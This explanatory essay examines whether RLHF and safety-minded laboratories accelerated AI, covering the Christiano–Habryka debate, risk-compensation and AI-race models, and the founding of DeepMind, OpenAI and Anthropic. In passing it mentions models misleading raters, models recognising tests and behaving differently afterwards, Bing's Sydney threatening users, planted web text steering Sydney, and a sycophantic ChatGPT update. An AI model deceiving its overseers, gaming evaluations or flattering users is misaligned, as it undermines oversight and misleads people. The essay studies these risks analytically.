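The direct safety gains were uneven. On tasks that required relying on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but it had no such advantage without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was no better on tests of social bias. These results make sense if training mostly made the model better at following instructions.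 During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm when the two conflicted.

The comparisons are limited evidence of commercial viability. The contractors were not the customers, and nobody measured what customers would pay. Many of the prompts came from people already using an early version of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

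The famous comparison between the small and large models also combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. The formula for the reward model can roughly separate them. An 85% preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points over GPT-3, and a 73% preference to a lead of about 1.0 point over the model that had only imitated good answers. Reinforcement learning would then account for nearly three-fifths of the improvement and imitation for the rest. The calculation is crude because preferences may not add up this neatly, but it suggests that both steps mattered.

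### The $10 billion argument

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped it up by a few days, including through his part in OpenAI's early language models. He also thought that RLHF was still not very important to AI companies' profits, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

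Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered almost its only difference from GPT-3.

Christiano pointed out that ChatGPT also had a stronger base model, a chat interface for ordinary users and easier access, and others in the discussion added that it was free. He thought that a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Most people had not noticed how much language models had improved until they saw ChatGPT. Leike's account partly supports both sides. He said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT, but OpenAI had made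 this one better aligned with what people wanted and put it in an accessible chat interface.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He asked Habryka to estimate how much the world would invest in AI in 2023, and Habryka guessed $200 to $500 billion, including what large companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. $10 billion is only 2% to 5% of that total. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower definition of investment, and said he would probably agree with an increase of this size.

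This agreement depended on Habryka's total, which was a guess. Another participant thought it was too high, because $50 billion at each of four big companies would pay for about 55,000 extra workers per company, and these companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. He thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely. If the world's total was $100 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a 10% increase, and the two men would have had less reason to agree.

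Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AI. Christiano estimated that raising AI investment by 2% to 5% would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building very advanced AI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. That would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into 3 to 10. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had a huge effect on competition between companies, which raised his average estimate further.

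Habryka estimated that ChatGPT sped up AI development by 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that, or 4 to 8 weeks, to RLHF. Christiano equated each week of acceleration with ten weeks of the whole field's safety research. At that rate, the acceleration Habryka attributed to RLHF would cancel out at least 40 to 80 weeks of the field's work, while Christiano's own estimate of three days would cancel out about a month. Christiano thought the rate had been lower in the past, so the real losses may be smaller. But RLHF would have to be a very important safety advance to justify itself on Habryka's figures, and only a fairly good one on Christiano's.

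Christiano also objected that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, and so does every other plausible cause, including GPT-3 and the decisions of Google's leaders, the credit may add up to more than the amount by which investment could have varied. He later conceded that effects do not add up this simply. If a hundred independent causes each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, they will often cancel each other out, and the total will typically vary by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, so many causes could have effects of this size. Another commenter pointed out that credit can legitimately add up to more than the total. If a company needed both of its founders, each can be credited with the whole company.

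### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano's main defence was that RLHF would have arrived anyway, so the useful question is how much investment it brought forward and by how long. The idea was not new. Christiano and colleagues cited human-feedback experiments from as early as 2009 and described their own contribution as scaling up the method. Christiano also expected that if ChatGPT had not shown people what AI could do, GPT-4 probably would have. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

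Habryka replied that companies interested mainly in capabilities had been slow to adopt the method. More than two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he knew of no such company with its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. However, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback, in September 2022. Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so it is not evidence that people outside this circle would have developed the method.

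The two also disagreed about John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, led the creation of ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who wanted to make useful things, would have built something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka thought Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have avoided the project if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. If Habryka is right, Schulman's work was itself an effect of the safety movement, so it cannot show what would have happened without the movement.

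Habryka also recalled that supporters of RLHF used to tell him the work probably would not happen without them. Another critic concluded that RLHF was either inevitable, and so had no benefit, or avoidable, and so did net harm. This is too simple, because making RLHF arrive earlier is itself an effect. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Christiano described his work on RLHF as "mostly a case of acceleration". A defender who uses this argument to discount the harms has to discount the safety benefits too.

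### Two comparisons

Comparing models trained with and without RLHF seemed to offer a more direct test of how much it mattered. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3.5 to developers, text-davinci-002 in early 2022 and text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT. It trained the earlier one by supervised fine-tuning and the later one by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better, which supports his view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

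This comparison is imperfect because the two models may have differed in their data as well as their training method. OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available at the time. The earlier model also seems to have learned from the answers that human reviewers rated most highly, which is preference training in the broad sense, though without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A small difference between the two models would therefore suggest that reinforcement learning was not essential, but it would not show that companies could have managed without human ratings.

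Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. One participant suspected that RLHF improved good answers only a little but did much more to prevent bad ones, and that fear of bad answers had kept companies from releasing chatbots. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen likewise argued that a model's accuracy on ordinary test questions is a poor guide to its commercial value once people try to abuse it. Bad answers matter more for some products than for others. Someone who asks for five drafts and uses the best is less troubled by a terrible one than a company is when its chatbot insults a customer.

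The other comparison was with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with users and threatened some of them. Branwen suggested that OpenAI had licensed Microsoft a model that lacked ChatGPT's RLHF training, and that Microsoft had rushed it out to beat Google. Habryka took this as evidence that the best alternative to RLHF produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable.

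However, Branwen's comment, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, was a guess that began "What if". Even if the guess was right, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had been through RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to influence it. A poor result from one hurried product does not show what a careful company could have achieved with imitation alone.

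Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, is a possible counterexample. It impressed many people at the time, apparently with little more than prompts and training on role-play dialogue, though it may also have used RLHF. Neither side had an example of a product that was similar to ChatGPT but known to have had no preference training of any kind. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that learning from human examples and ratings made language models much easier to sell, but that reinforcement learning was not clearly necessary for this.

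### The benefits and the overhang

Christiano claims that RLHF has several safety benefits to weigh against any acceleration it caused. He thinks that researchers need to solve the simple problems before they can make much progress on the hard ones, and that it is difficult to interest other people in how RLHF might fail before anyone has built it. RLHF also lets researchers create realistic examples of the failures they fear, such as a model that learns to mislead the people rating it. More ambitious plans use the same components, and the engineering experience is useful even for plans that do not.

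These benefits depend on whether RLHF leads to something better. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues at OpenAI did not think RLHF would scale to much more capable systems. Christiano agrees that the basic method has serious problems, since the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to judge and a deceptive system could cause trouble too quickly for anyone to respond, but he believes improved versions could work for systems moderately more capable than people. He accepts that if the whole approach is impractical, most of the benefits would not be real, which would be a powerful argument against having worked on it.

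Christiano finds the criticism about timing most convincing. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and became promising only with stronger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundredth the size of those they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and left companies to develop RLHF when they needed it. If so, much of the benefit of having RLHF early was never realized, but the harm from acceleration, however large or small, still occurred.

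Christiano also applies his overhang argument to RLHF, arguing that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up abruptly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that if AI were delayed by a year now, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of that delay. If ChatGPT had been released later, the public debate would also have started later. If a much stronger model had been the first to get governments' attention, they would have had less time before facing AI's most serious dangers.

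This makes the publicity around ChatGPT less harmful than an equal amount of general acceleration, but even Christiano thought it was probably harmful on balance. The publicity did lead to political action, such as the international summit on AI safety that the British government held in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It also attracted investment, most of which went into capabilities. One critic suspected that the public concern could not have come without the excitement and funding, since the excitement seemed to be a large part of what worried people.

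Another critic replied that an overhang is dangerous only if people rush to use it up, and that it would be better to persuade them not to. That would be excellent, but refraining from RLHF does nothing to bring it about. The critic's stronger point was that although safety researchers learn more by studying more advanced systems, those systems also give everyone else, including careless developers, more opportunities.

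Christiano agrees that alignment contributes to other harms from AI because it helps the technology work, including for an authoritarian government that wants to replace its officials and soldiers with obedient machines. But he thinks withholding alignment research gives up more than almost any other way of slowing AI down, and that limiting computing power or capabilities research would be much better. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax system in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. Safety researchers can choose their own projects, but they do not control the supply of chips. Their realistic alternative to RLHF in 2017 was a different research project, so RLHF's benefits have to be measured against that project's likely results.

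### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since found simpler ways to learn from preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting language models to new languages, describes three of them. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Identity policy optimisation also learns directly from pairs of answers, but makes different assumptions about how choices reflect preferences. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. AI systems can also supply many of the judgements. Since 2022, Anthropic has used models to compare answers against written principles, which fits Christiano's expectation that models might one day predict people's preferences well enough to make much of the human data unnecessary.

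The larger change is training with automatic checks. A model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program tests whether the result is correct, and reinforcement learning rewards correct results. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed that a model could learn long chains of reasoning from such checks without human examples of reasoning. For R1, a more polished version of the model, DeepSeek added human-readable examples and a final round of training that used preference-based reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

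Automatic checks work best where there is a right answer, and companies still use preferences to train a model's tone, judgement and conduct in conversation. Users' approval is commercially valuable, but training a model to win it can produce behaviour that its developers do not want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and said that a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

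Because of these developments, preference training drives a smaller share of AI progress today. This fits Christiano's view that it mostly brought forward a commercial success that better models would soon have achieved anyway. But the developments don't show how much preference training mattered in 2022, when companies had no comparable way to train a general-purpose chatbot on automatic checks.

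They also suggest a route to acceleration that the $10 billion argument left out. Training with automatic checks closely resembles the third step of RLHF, with a checking program in place of the reward model. OpenAI's early work on RLHF required a lot of new software for training large language models, and engineers who had learned to apply reinforcement learning to these models could reuse that experience. If this brought reasoning models forward by even a month, it would outweigh the few days that Christiano estimated for his own work. But reinforcement learning was already a large field whose researchers had their own reasons to try language models, so a delay in RLHF might have delayed reasoning models very little.

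## Can a real safety advance lead developers to take more risk?

A safety method that adds nothing to AI capabilities can still raise the risk of catastrophe if developers respond to it by taking more chances. They might release a model more widely, connect it to more important systems or train its successor sooner. Economists use the term risk compensation for cases where people take more risk because an activity becomes, or seems to become, safer. This usually offsets only part of a safety gain, and overall risk rises only if the added risk is greater than the risk the method removes.

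### Peltzman's seat belts

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of the 1966 rules that required American cars to have seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no fall in deaths. He concluded that the devices saved some lives inside cars, but that people drove less carefully, which led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

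Later research mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the devices' benefits far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. In an interview for *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

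People who are competing may compensate more for safety improvements by taking extra risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers gain much more from extra speed than commuters do, and AI developers are arguably more like racing drivers in this respect.

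### How much compensation is too much?

Total risk is roughly the hazard of each deployment multiplied by the number of deployments. It rises if deployment grows by a larger factor than the hazard falls. More exactly, if each of n deployments independently has a probability h of causing a disaster, then:

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose a safety advance cuts the hazard of each deployment from 10% to 5%, and developers respond by making three deployments instead of one. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 10% to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the advance's efficacy is about −43%. With two deployments, the risk would have stayed at about 10%.

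Increased deployment can cancel out a small safety advance much more easily than a large one. If a method removes 10% of the hazard, deployment has to grow by only about 11% to cancel the benefit. If it removes 90%, deployment has to grow tenfold. A safety advance can also create a danger that did not exist before, if a company would have withheld a model at a 10% risk but releases it once the risk falls to 5%.

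The calculation assumes that deployments fail independently. If they all run copies of the same model and would fail for the same reason, the chance of disaster stays at 5% however many there are. Wider deployment could still make a disaster worse.

Developers have reason to accept more risk than the public would want, both because they face competition and because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people. If a developer bore all the harm itself, it would accept extra risk only in return for something it valued more.

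### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when µ is low.

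A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the result is:

P(disaster) = 1 − µ / (e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

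When µ and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces that probability to zero.

Information can also make the race more dangerous. If µ is 2 and two teams have an enmity of 1, they take full precautions when neither knows its own capability or its rival's. The probability of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak knows it has to cut corners to win, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to do the same to stay ahead.

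Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the probability of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The result about information has not held up well in later models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites work by two of the three and a colleague in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

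Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include a safety advance, but a small change adds one. Suppose a new method multiplies the danger at every level of precaution by k, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability k × (1 − s). If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster becomes 1 − kµ / (e × n), as long as the teams have precautions left to drop. The table shows the result for two teams with µ and e equal to 1.

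| Danger removed at every level of precaution | Share of precautions that teams drop | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% |
| 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% | 25% |

A modest safety advance raises the risk here. It makes cutting corners less dangerous, so teams cut more of them, stopping only when a catastrophe is so likely to destroy the prize that winning is not worth another shortcut. Once teams have dropped every precaution, they have no more corners to cut, so any further advance lowers the risk. The advance has to remove more than half of the danger before the risk falls below its starting level.

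### When safety advances still help

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. In the paper's model, a company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety advance lets the company have more safety at the same performance, but the company can instead use some or all of the gain to build a more powerful and riskier system.

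Companies stop trading extra safety for performance at the model's "performance boundary," where further performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary therefore keeps the extra safety. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, infers that safety advances may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. Somewhat careful companies still have room to become more reckless, and only a large advance is certain to make them safer.

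The group thinks an advance is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In the model, this happens only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The two-team calculation above also assumes such an advance and a specific rule for winning. If a method works well on today's systems but poorly on more powerful ones, companies have less reason to rush towards the powerful ones.

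Developers can also overcompensate for a safety advance by taking the technology further, even if they keep all their precautions. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep scaling up their technology while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits. Suppose another year of progress always raises profits by 10%, and the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point each year. The firms stop after ten years, with a cumulative 39% chance of disaster. If a safety method halves the hazard rate at every stage, they continue for twenty years, and the chance rises to 63%. A monopolist would do the same in this example, so competition does not cause the increase. If profits stopped growing after twelve years, firms using the safety method would stop then, with a 30% chance of disaster,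 which is lower than the 39% without the method.

That example depends heavily on profits that keep growing at the same rate. It also assumes that firms can see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. Better monitoring mostly helps, but if the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a small improvement can do harm by encouraging each to wait for the other to stop first.

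### How much of the gain is lost?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three laboratories. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research, from the time AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, the laboratories use 50% of their computing power for this research, the period lasts 18 months, and they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

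The difference comes from what each laboratory gains by going faster. Under the common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points, made up as follows:

- 0.25 points because it prefers to receive its profits earlier.
- 0.5 points because it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
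- 7.5 points because a head start improves its chance of winning the commercial contest.

Removing the contest while leaving everything else in place would lower the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already bears all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. Gan's average of these two figures is 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the corresponding figures are 69%, 20% and 44%.

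These figures are illustrative, not measured. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to spend 50% on research. The contest accounts for a large share of the 8.3 points mostly because of how Gan set its strength.

Gan also calculated what happens when safety research becomes more productive. If it produces 25% more knowledge and the laboratories do not change their behaviour, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But in Gan's model they raise their research spending to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. This is a relative reduction of about 12% instead of 16%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so safety research still helped considerably.

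A safety advance can even slow the race. When Gan made safety research a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the laboratories spent 95% on capabilities and the risk rose to 89%. A laboratory gains little from delay if safety researchers achieve little in the extra time, so from that starting point, better safety research would give it a reason to wait.

### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of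 ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize worth £2.

Winners who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups. The last column of the table shows this maximum multiplied by the average share of unsafe choices.

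| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Approximate risk for a winner who made average choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

The comparison between 90% and 60% is a fair test of risk compensation. Players would have had to raise their share of unsafe choices from 56% to about 85% to cancel out the lower danger at 60%, but they did not raise it at all. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%, but found a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations.

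Players did take more risk when the maximum was only 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation. This could not have backfired, since even someone who always played unsafe would have faced a risk of just 10%, but players increased their risk-taking by much less than they could have. The difference is also uncertain, because the researchers added the 10% group later, it contained many more South Africans than the 60% group, and the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for such characteristics.

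Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race either. Their opponents' behaviour predicted it better. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Another analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risk than others throughout, found a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance.

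The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that included first-round choices. After a player had made an unsafe choice, being further ahead tended to raise their odds of making another. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against treating the results as causal.

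A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas economists worry most about AI harming other people. People might compensate more if most of the harm fell on strangers, or less if they felt responsible for it.

### When only careful developers adopt a method

So far we have assumed that every developer has the same safety methods. If a method is expensive, perhaps only the careful developers will use it, and the cost may slow them down. They would then be safer but less likely to be in the lead.

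Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk of disaster is 5% if the careful developer wins and 20% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 12.5%. A new method lowers the careful developer's risk to 2%, but using it causes a delay that cuts that developer's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. The overall risk rises to 14.6% (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%). The method raises the overall risk if it reduces the careful developer's chance of winning to below about 42%.

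The conclusion depends on how much the method costs and on the assumption that only the winner is dangerous. If a careless developer in second place can also cause a disaster, a careful developer's win reduces the risk by less. Rivals may also slow down when one developer does. In Gan's model, when one of the three laboratories cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. The other two slow down partly because they are now more likely to win, so they have less to gain from extra speed.

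Making a method cheaper avoids much of the problem, because careless developers may then adopt it too. A legal requirement would also put developers on an equal footing, if it applied to all of them.

### False assurance

A safety measure can also lead developers to take more risk if they overestimate how much it helps. Suppose a method lowers the risk of catastrophe from each deployment from 10% to 9%, but developers believe it has fallen to 5%. They make two deployments instead of one, expecting the total risk to stay at about 10%, but it rises to about 17%.

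This differs from ordinary risk compensation because the developers are taking more risk than they intend. Better information would change their minds without any law or agreement, as long as they wanted to know. Tests that reveal unexpected danger can therefore lower risk even if they don't make any system safer.

Tests give less assurance if models can recognise them, since a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Partial safety work can also hide a problem. If engineers fix every small, visible failure but not the underlying cause, they lose the warnings that might have made them stop.

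Outside pressure can make false assurance more likely. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company under pressure from critics, regulators or outside assessors will choose measures that satisfy them. These may not be the measures that reduce risk most. A measure chosen for its appearance could increase the public's confidence more than its safety. But such pressure may also be the only reason a reluctant company takes any safety measures.

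### Can richer developers afford more safety?

Defenders of safety work that also helps developers reply that a richer or more capable developer can be more careful. A Redwood Research post makes this argument about a reasonable developer that is rushing because of a less responsible rival. If extra progress is worth less to such a developer the faster it is already moving, making it more capable will lead it to spend more on safety. The post adds that the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

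Jensen and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can turn its resources to safety. This assumes that the developer wants performance only to win.

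Smaller subsidies can do harm, even when they go to the more careful developer. The careless rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to add enough safety to compensate. Sometimes it is better to subsidise the careless developer, because it then feels less pressure to cut corners and the careful developer is less tempted to do so in response.

Which developer it is better to subsidise also depends on why one is more careful than the other. If the careful developer believes that safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks it is very easy, subsidising the careful one is better, provided that their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careful developer simply considers a disaster worse than its rival does, subsidising the rival is often better. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations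 of assumptions, but did not prove them mathematically.

In the same model, making computing power cheaper for identical developers increases safety only if systems become safer when developers scale up their spending on safety and performance together. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving every firm more resources always brings forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Whether the extra resources make that arrival more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical value.

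In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team's lead over the second team can matter more than how capable the teams are. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if the lead is 0.2 and 20% if it is 0.8. If both teams become more capable by the same amount, the lead and the risk stay the same.

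## Did laboratories founded for safety intensify the race?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who believed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, which owned DeepMind, to build it, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI. Critics say that each new laboratory intensified the race. Defenders reply that other companies would have raced anyway, and that careful companies make the rest more careful. There is good evidence that safety-minded people sped up the development of language models between 2018 and 2020. The laboratories' overall effect on risk is much less clear, because it depends on how much they have changed their rivals' behaviour.

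### Three foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. People who shared this worry helped the company raise money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that a powerful AI could destroy humanity, introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become concerned about AI, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

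In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Elon Musk by email that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with several other founders and $1 billion in pledges. Two of those founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in a 2017 email that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AI dictatorship. Both emails became public during Musk's legal dispute with OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious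 project that came close to building general AI first, and to help that project instead.

Anthropic's founders, led by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the aim as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. The journalist Karen Hao, who published a book about OpenAI in 2025, reports that the group also believed Altman had manipulated colleagues who disagreed with him, and that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The founders felt they had to hurry because the cost of training a leading model was rising so fast that a new company would soon be unable to compete. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded AI safety work before his conviction for fraud, led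 the second.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing a critic, but the emails and the lists of investors support the basic point that warnings about AI brought founders and money into the field. The field had other attractions too. Hassabis and Legg also wanted to build general AI for its benefits, and Google had its own team working on large neural networks by 2011.

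Musk started another laboratory, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

### The scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei oversaw safety research at OpenAI, including early work on RLHF. According to Hao, he wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it and give it feedback. This was one reason he began working with Alec Radford, who had created the first GPT model. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion.

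In January 2020 ten OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of them, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, would soon help to found Anthropic. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as the model grows. If data and computing power are plentiful, the loss L of a model with N parameters is approximately:

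L = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% lower loss, since 10^−0.076 is 0.84. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's multiplies N by 117 and lowers the predicted loss by about 30%. The formula let a company forecast part of the return on a much larger model before paying for it, when previously it had to gamble on the result.

Hao reports that researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was providing for OpenAI. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful developers caught up.

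This plan would work only if OpenAI controlled the release and rivals learned little from its work, and neither condition held. OpenAI started offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Amodei's group felt that Altman had made the decision before they had a real say. Other developers learned what to try from the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. The work also helped OpenAI raise money. In April 2019 its researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last important sceptic at Microsoft about funding OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

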